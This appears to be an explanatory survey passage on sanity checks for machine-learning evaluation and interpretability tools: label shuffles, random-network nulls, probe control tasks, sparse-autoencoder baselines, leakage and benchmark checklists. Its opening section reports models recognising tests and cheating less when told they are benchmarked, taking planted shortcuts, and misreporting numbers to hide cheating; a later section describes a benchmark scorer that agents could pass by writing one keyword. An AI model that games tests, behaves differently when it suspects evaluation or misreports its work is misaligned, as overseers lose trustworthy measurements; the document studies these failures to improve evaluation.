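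Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects its models' choices by examining their internal activity during simulated situations. It found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that this doesn't show how the choices changed, or by how much. To learn that, researchers need to run the same task with and without whatever reveals the test.

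*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment by a researcher at Goodhart Labs. The task contained a planted shortcut, and one of the two conditions added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

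peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The added line may also have worked as a hint. Telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour suggests that its behaviour matters, much as the Dreadnode warnings did. A useful control would be a line saying that the benchmark measures speed. If that reduced cheating equally, recognising a test would be the likelier cause.

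Other results in the same post also suggest that Fable 5.2 treats planted shortcuts differently from accidental ones. Its average cheating rate on Goodhart Labs' benchmark was about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Yet it exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming task. In some runs on the benchmark, it also misreported the numbers its solution used, which at first made the cheating look like a scoring error.

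Another way to look for recognition is to run a task in two versions, one with a shortcut and one without. If a model stops early more often when the shortcut is available, then the shortcut affects the model, but the timing alone doesn't show why. The model could have finished early by using the shortcut, or given up early because it suspected a trap.

If models can recognise tests, a low cheating rate is hard to interpret. The security company Gray Swan ran each model five times through 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% (one run in 125) for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's high rate is clear evidence of a problem, at least in situations like these. Astra's low rate could mean that it seldom cheats in general, or only that it seldom cheats in scenarios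 it can recognise as tests.

Impossible tasks are especially prone to this problem because contradictory tests are a strong clue that someone has tampered with the task. Null agents are not affected because they do nothing and so have no behaviour to change. More realistic tests should help with the other checks. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. OpenAI also monitors its models while its staff use them for real work, where there is no test to recognise.

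## Do the tools that explain models pass the same checks?

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out what it relies on. Three kinds of tool are common. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that mattered most for a network's answer. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item matches a concept people can name.

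Explanation tools are hard to score because researchers usually don't know the right explanation. But researchers can run a tool on a null model, such as a network with random weights. If the output looks as convincing for the null model as for the trained model, it isn't evidence of what the trained model learned.

### Saliency maps of random networks

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for an answer. For a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a change in the weights changes the explanation. Other methods adjust the gradient to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

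In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests on saliency methods. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that explains what a network learned should change in both tests.

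| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed, with almost no change under random weights |
| Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two | Failed in the same way |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Mixed, because the numbers changed but the object stayed visible |

The result is mixed because these methods multiply the gradient by the input, or do something close to it. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore appears in the map even when the gradient is random.

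Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A person who sees a bird outlined may think the outline shows why the network classified the image as a bird. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye is unreliable, and that methods that fail their tests can't help developers debug a model.

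### Was the task to blame?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task had confounded these results. The digit pictures contain nothing but the digit. A random network's map might highlight the digit because nothing else stands out, and a trained network's map should highlight it because it determines the answer. The two maps would then be alike even if the method worked perfectly. Photographs with one object in the centre could have the same effect.

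They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and should differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both networks were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. When the picture combined an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both.

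These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. But on ordinary photographs, its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, so a developer still couldn't use them to tell whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also present only example maps, which readers have to judge by eye, and they tested random weights but not shuffled labels.

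They also concluded that the check has a weakness. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on their tasks, so the check gave no reason to prefer either. Yet the choice matters a great deal, because different methods can give widely different explanations. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as whether a method compares a pixel with black or with an average value.

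### Random tags for words

A probe raises a different difficulty because it is itself trained. Suppose a probe labels each word's part of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may represent grammar, or the probe may have memorised that "dog" is usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In a *control task*, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in both the training and test text. "Dog" might always be tagged as an adverb, for example. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

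Each word must keep the same tag, just as all of a patient's recordings must keep the same shuffled diagnosis, because otherwise memorising would not help. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

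The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well with meaningless tags. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such low selectivity means that researchers can't tell where the accuracy came from. It doesn't prove that ELMo lacks grammatical information.

Selectivity can also change how researchers compare a model's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe on both the real task and the control task.

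This explanation points to a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity ranked it as the worst probe in the study, although another test had ranked it as the best. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. To predict a random tag, a probe needs information that identifies the word, and a language model's activations normally contain it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described using the activations, so memorising many separate facts counts against a probe.

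Control tasks are still used, and some probes pass them easily. One task in *Refit the Probe* (2026) was parity, which has two possible answers. Control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on it, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

More recent controls also account for other cues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link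 between individual states and their labels. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. The network may not use it, just as the balanced disease model kept information about the photoacoustic scanner without relying on it.

### Autoencoders trained on random language models

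A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of dictionary items, usually called features. That is too many for people to examine, so researchers automate the work. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it, such as "words about measurement". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. Accurate predictions result in a high *auto-interpretability* score.

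Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of both versions with similar accuracy.

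They also included a negative control that replaced every word with new random noise each time it appeared. Auto-interpretability scores for this control were near chance, so the scores can fall when there is no consistent structure to find.

The result depends on the model and the data. With the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that the scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues had found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

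Another measure did distinguish the large models. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

H = −Σ *p*_i log₂ *p*_i,

where *p*_i is the share of the activity that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. Their features mostly responded to one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe and predict.

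Finding such features in a random network isn't necessarily a mistake, because even a random network computes something. Suppose that each input *x* combines a few active concepts from a long list *z*, so that *x* = *Dz* for some matrix *D*. A layer of random weights *W* turns this into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The same few concepts are still active, but different directions represent them. An autoencoder that finds these concepts describes the random network correctly, though it would be wrong to conclude that training created them. Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledged that random networks can carry useful information about an image because of their design.

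Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. According to a comment under the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the automated scoring partly explained them. That fits the paper's later change of title, from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one about the metrics' failure.

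Another check is to train new autoencoders from different starting points and see whether the same features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high interpretability scores for a random version of GPT-2, but the features found in that model did not recur. A feature that recurs is therefore better evidence than a high interpretability score alone.

### Autoencoders with random parts

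*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in activation space. The researchers made three baselines: one fixed the encoder's weights at random values, one fixed the decoder's directions at random, and one let those directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

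The best baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept such as a text's topic from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

These figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

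| Version | Predicting concepts | Editing facts | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.720 | 85.2% |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.659 | 0.728 | 78.5% |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.692 | 0.554 | 57.0% |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.638 | 0.641 | 47.5% |

Every baseline fell clearly short of the trained autoencoder in at least one column. In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers in total, the trained version was significantly better in 21 for predicting concepts, 20 for editing and all 30 for explaining variation. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, though the gaps are often small.

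The baseline that did best at editing was also far from random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This allows a learned component of up to 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions there typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can reflect a lot of learning. However, when the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a component of only 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the concept prediction score to 0.637.

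The editing score is a poor measure in some settings. Half of it depends on leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variation in the activations and predicted concepts no better than chance, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Because this broken autoencoder scored almost as high as the trained one, the editing score can't show here that random parts work well.

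Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, largely the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are currently evaluated, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

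*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that criticism. It audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. The checks included tests on artificial data with known features, repeated runs on the same autoencoder, and comparisons of snapshots taken during training, which can expose a score that gets worse as the autoencoder learns. Two of SAEBench's measures failed more than one check, and Chanin recommends abandoning them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

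### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis at the time found small regions of the brain whose activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

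*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI has a harder version of the same problem. It begins with an easy case, in which BERT with random weights reads 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlate significantly with whether the review is positive, but correcting for the number of patterns tested should remove these correlations. Other results from random models are not due to luck. For example, a probe trained on a random BERT can predict sentiment well above chance, because the activations still reflect which words were in the review.

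The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random ones. The calculation is the same as for label shuffling, but with 100 random networks instead of 100 shuffles. In the paper's main test of sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

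The other layers may still contain information about grammar, since much of it is already available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures only what the trained network adds.

Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers with which a language model first represents each word, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would also have attributed to them much that was already in the embeddings.

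### Choosing a null

A null can also be too easy to beat. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks that learn to solve equations from physics, such as Burgers' equation, which describes how a wave steepens into a shock. To test whether a network represents the separate terms of its equation, such as the diffusion term, they used a probe to predict each term's value at many points in space and time from the network's activations.

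An obvious null, shuffling those values among the points, is too easy to beat. The real values vary smoothly from point to point, and so do a network's activations, so almost any smooth quantity will be easier to predict from the activations than a shuffled one. Every concept the researchers tried beat this null easily, so beating it gave no evidence about what the network had learned.

The researchers instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. For Burgers' equation, the probe explained 66% of the variation in the diffusion term, but less than 8% in 95% of the comparison networks. The researchers then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. In one case, the probe explained 99% of the variation, compared with 15% for the comparison networks. Networks that had failed to solve their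 equation also lacked this structure.

| Null | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| Values shuffled among points | The quantity varies smoothly, as the activations do |
| Untrained network | Training made a difference |
| Trained embeddings with random later layers | The later layers added something |
| Network trained on another equation | The structure is specific to this equation or its solution |

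The result in the last row has two possible explanations. The network might represent the diffusion term because it was trained on the equation, or because any network that reproduces the same shock would have to represent something similar. Comparing it with a network fitted directly to the solution, without the equation, would distinguish between these explanations.

### When several explanations fit

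According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Comparisons with random networks can't solve this. The paper illustrates the problem with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often explain a network by looking for a small set of parts that reproduces its behaviour when they switch off everything else. Here either A or B alone is enough, so this method gives two different explanations.

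Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. But researchers can force one of the network's units to 1 while the input is 0.

| | Correct in normal use? | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation using only A | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation using only B | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation using both | Yes | 1 | 1 |

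Only the explanation that includes both units predicts the network's output in every case.

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, so only one explanation is true. The paper doesn't reject this view, but points out that researchers still need evidence that singles out the true explanation. In the example, it was obvious which units to force, but large networks can contain backup routes that operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

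## Should sanity checks be routine, and what should a report contain?

Critics found many of the faults described so far only after publication. If sanity checks were routine, researchers would look for such faults themselves before anyone relied on a model's score. The main argument for routine checks is that people who look for faults often find them.

### How common the faults are

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, covering 648 papers in 30 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post in the two researchers' newsletter, AI Snake Oil, suggests the true total is far higher.

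Of the 41 reviews on the list, 20 state both how many papers they examined and how many had errors. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% in a review of brain imaging to 100% in one of satellite imaging. The list can't give a rate for science as a whole, because it includes only work that found errors. Reviewers may also choose fields they already distrust, so the average field could have a lower rate.

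An error can remove the evidence for a paper's conclusion without making the conclusion false. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers that reported that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were not substantially better. They add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

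No single check would catch everything on the list. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole pipeline exposes a missing test set, or features chosen using the test labels. In a review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had errors, including inputs that give away the answer, information from the future, and related cases in both the training and the test data. An ordinary shuffle would miss most such faults, just as it misses confounders.

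A related weakness is that papers on language-model benchmarks often give no evidence of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave such evidence, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Deciding what counts as evidence takes judgement, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

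### Could other evidence replace the checks?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging both a model's accuracy and the reasoning steps it writes down, because accuracy doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Judging the steps can reveal bad reasoning, but only if they are the ones that produced the answer, which also needs testing.

Another approach is to compare benchmarks with each other. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others. This is useful evidence that the tests have something in common, but it could be a shortcut or that all the tests have leaked into training data.

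### What the checks cost

Some sanity checks take almost no computation. An agent that does nothing needs no training, and an input-removal test on a finished model takes about as much computation as scoring it a second time. Shuffling labels takes more because every shuffle needs a new training run. A researcher needs at least 19 shuffles to reach a *p*-value of 0.05, since 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05. Running that many is easy with a small medical classifier but impractical with a leading language model.

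Skipping a check can do more harm. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist for agent benchmarks to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One type of attack uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause. The scorer searched the database's log for that word, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere, even if the database didn't pause. This fault had inflated the agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points.

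### Measuring the strength of the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

Λ = Pr(result | claim true) / Pr(result | claim false).

As with the placebo tests, multiplying the claim's odds before the result by this ratio gives its odds afterward, so a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

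In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that researchers pay too little attention to the bottom of this fraction. Their main example is software that uses brain activity to reconstruct what a person is looking at. An image generator fills in the details, so the picture looks realistic even if the brain signal contributed almost nothing. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, the ratio is only 1.06.

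A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, success is 90 times as likely with a genuine reconstruction. But the 1% is an assumption until someone measures it with a negative control, such as brain signals matched with the wrong pictures. If the candidates differ in obvious ways, the control might succeed 30% of the time, and the ratio would be only 3.

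The table shows what one success would mean for a claim that started with a probability of 10%.

| Test | Success if genuine | Success of the control | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Picked from 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 91% |
| Picked from 100, with revealing candidates | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Picked from 100, best of 20 analyses | 90% | 18% | 5 | 35% |

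The last row shows why the control has to go through the whole procedure. If researchers try 20 independent analyses, each with a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, and report the most successful, the chance of at least one lucky success is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A control that uses only one analysis would still give 1%, making the evidence look about 18 times as strong as it is.

These ratios apply to one success, not to a whole test. If the real system gets 90 of 100 right and the control gets 30, the system is almost certainly better than the control, but the ratio of 3 means that any one correct answer is weak evidence that the system used the brain signal for that answer. The ratios for independent successes multiply, so four successes would give 3⁴, or 81. Successes that come from the same shortcut are not independent, so adding more of them soon stops strengthening the evidence.

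The control's score is uncertain too. If the control succeeds once in 100 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. If the real system succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio of its success rate to the control's could be as low as 17 or in the thousands. Reporting a ratio of 90 therefore requires a large control experiment to support it.

Passing a sanity check also has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of passing if the claim is true divided by the chance of passing if the rival explanation is true. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the rival explanation is that the model recognises only the hospital. The ratio is then about 1 for a full label shuffle and much higher for a shuffle within each hospital.

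Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that a clean control is sometimes impossible to build, and that a badly designed one can contain its own cues. The ratio also depends on what the control removes, so a report should describe the control along with the ratio.

### What existing standards ask for

Several groups have written checklists for researchers. A group of 19 researchers led from Princeton wrote one of them, REFORMS, for scientific studies that use machine learning (Lyon, 2024, *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*). It has 32 items (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023, *REFORMS*). The table compares REFORMS with two checklists for benchmarks.

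| Checklist | Meant for | Relevant requests | Sanity checks requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Science based on machine learning | Reasons to rule out leakage, suitable baselines, uncertainty, evidence that results hold elsewhere | None by name |
| Bean and colleagues | Language-model benchmarks | A precise definition of the ability, control of unrelated skills, error analysis | Tests for contamination, varied versions of questions |
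| Zhu and colleagues | Agent benchmarks | Isolation of the agent from the answers, statistical significance, human baselines | An agent that does nothing, a reference solution |

Under REFORMS, researchers justify their belief that there is no leakage, but a sincere justification can be wrong. For example, a researcher may not realise that choosing features using all the data was a mistake. A label shuffle could reveal the mistake even if the researcher doesn't understand leakage. REFORMS also covers whether each input is legitimate for the task, which a shuffle can't show, so the two approaches work best together.

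Official guidance is mostly voluntary and still developing. The US standards agency NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A separate NIST report recommends using explicit statistical models to estimate uncertainty and tries them on 22 language models. The July guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, where sanity checks matter most.

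Tests can also underestimate a model. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that developers who sign the code must use test methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. When the test is for a dangerous ability, a score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high, so it is especially important to test the scorer with a reference solution.

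### How often researchers follow them

Zhu and colleagues' assessments of ten agent benchmarks give some idea of current reporting practice. Six of the ten reports included a human or other non-AI baseline, three described measures against contamination, and one gave statistical significance. Only the GAIA report included a trivial agent, which was a search engine rather than an agent that does nothing. The sample is small and consists of popular benchmarks, so less prominent ones may differ.

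Checklists can change habits. Around half of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as encouraging, though researchers may have been starting to share more code and data anyway.

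It is easier to get researchers to appear to comply with a rule than to get them to follow it. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, but for 93% of the papers they never did. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) describe researchers uploading empty placeholder files to satisfy a code-sharing rule. They list 44 questionable practices but don't estimate how common each one is.

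### Arguments against a compulsory set of checks

If conferences or regulators required a fixed set of checks, researchers might run them by rote and trust the results too much. Zhu and colleagues' own example report shows how this can happen. It covers BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. An agent that did nothing scored 0%, which they took as confirmation that the scoring was rigorous. Yet they also reported that 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 were wrong. A do-nothing agent fails whether the reference query is right or wrong, so its score could not have revealed these errors.

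When Zhu and colleagues allowed for the wrong references and for chance, the system in first place could have ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth. Their calculation makes the crude assumption that a wrong reference always reverses the verdict. Still, the check that the benchmark passed did not reveal any of this uncertainty.

A second problem is that developers can train on published checks. This makes a model without the intended ability more likely to pass, so the check's likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Leech and colleagues mention developers who quietly train away famous failures, though the evidence is anecdotal. NIST's new testing programme avoids the problem by using blind data not meant for training (Defense One, 2026). It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

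But outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they never see, and Leech and colleagues list secret evaluation data among the practices that prevent others from auditing a result. Zhu and colleagues favour publishing part of a benchmark and its scoring program while keeping some questions private. Another option is to generate new questions for each test, as BeyondBench does.

Requiring many checks would also produce false alarms. If a sound model undergoes ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A stricter threshold lowers this figure but makes real faults easier to miss. For example, in the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, a correction for multiple tests reduced the number of significant drops from eight to one.

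Reporting only some of the checks that were run can hide a fault. Suppose each of ten independent checks would detect a model's fault 80% of the time. The chance that the faulty model passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A developer who ran all ten could therefore usually report a pass on a sensitive check and leave out the failures.

Different claims need different checks. Removing the protein makes sense when testing a model of drug binding but is meaningless for an agent that books flights. Some results hardly need a sanity check because others can verify them directly. Kapoor and colleagues say this of a predicted drug whose properties a laboratory can measure, and Kamitani and Shirakawa say it of a computer-checked proof. Kamitani and Shirakawa also defend exploratory work, in which a result with a ratio near 1 can still suggest a good hypothesis.

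Some suspected faults also turn out to be minor. Researchers had worried that reusing the same test set for years would lead them to choose models that suited it by accident. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 surveys by Liao, Taori and colleagues, found that many evaluation failures recur across the field, but it also cites studies in which a decade of reuse had caused little or no such overfitting on popular benchmarks. Researchers needed new test sets to establish this, so the example is a reason to run checks without assuming the result.

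These objections are good reasons not to require the same checks of everyone, but they don't justify publishing an important score with no check at all. A journal or conference could ask researchers to name the most plausible rival explanation for their main result, and either report a test that could have supported that explanation or explain why no such test was possible. Similarly, Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, but they want benchmark makers to publish their answers and explain each item they skipped.

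### A short protocol

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 400 multiple-choice questions about bar charts, and its developers therefore say that it can read them. They could check the claim as follows.

1. **State the claim.** "The model compares the heights of bars" is easier to test than "the model understands charts".
2. **Name the rival explanation.** The model may answer from general knowledge. It doesn't need a chart to know that India has more people than France.
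3. **Choose the alteration.** Redraw each chart with different heights so that another of the listed answers becomes correct, and leave the question unchanged. As a control, make a second copy that changes only the colours, so the answer should stay the same.
4. **Predict the result.** Before running the test, write down that a model that reads the bars should score about 80% on both copies. One that relies on general knowledge should keep its old answers, which are now wrong on the charts with new heights. Decide how large a drop would count against the claim.
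5. **Match the difficulty.** Make the differences between the new bars as easy to see as those between the old ones, and draw all the charts with the same software. Ask some people to answer both versions, in case the new charts are harder to read.
6. **Run the whole pipeline.** Use the same instructions and scoring program throughout. If the developers tried ten prompts on the original charts and kept the best, they should repeat that choice on the altered ones. If the claim is about a training method, they should repeat the training too.
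7. **Report uncertainty and failures.** If the model gets 248 of the 400 charts with new heights right, report 62% with a 95% interval of 57% to 67%. Also give the share of charts it got right in both versions, how often its wrong answers matched the old ones, and the results of every check planned, including any that failed or that the developers abandoned. With these results, the developers could still say that the model reads many charts, but they could no longer present the original 80% as a measure of how well it does so.
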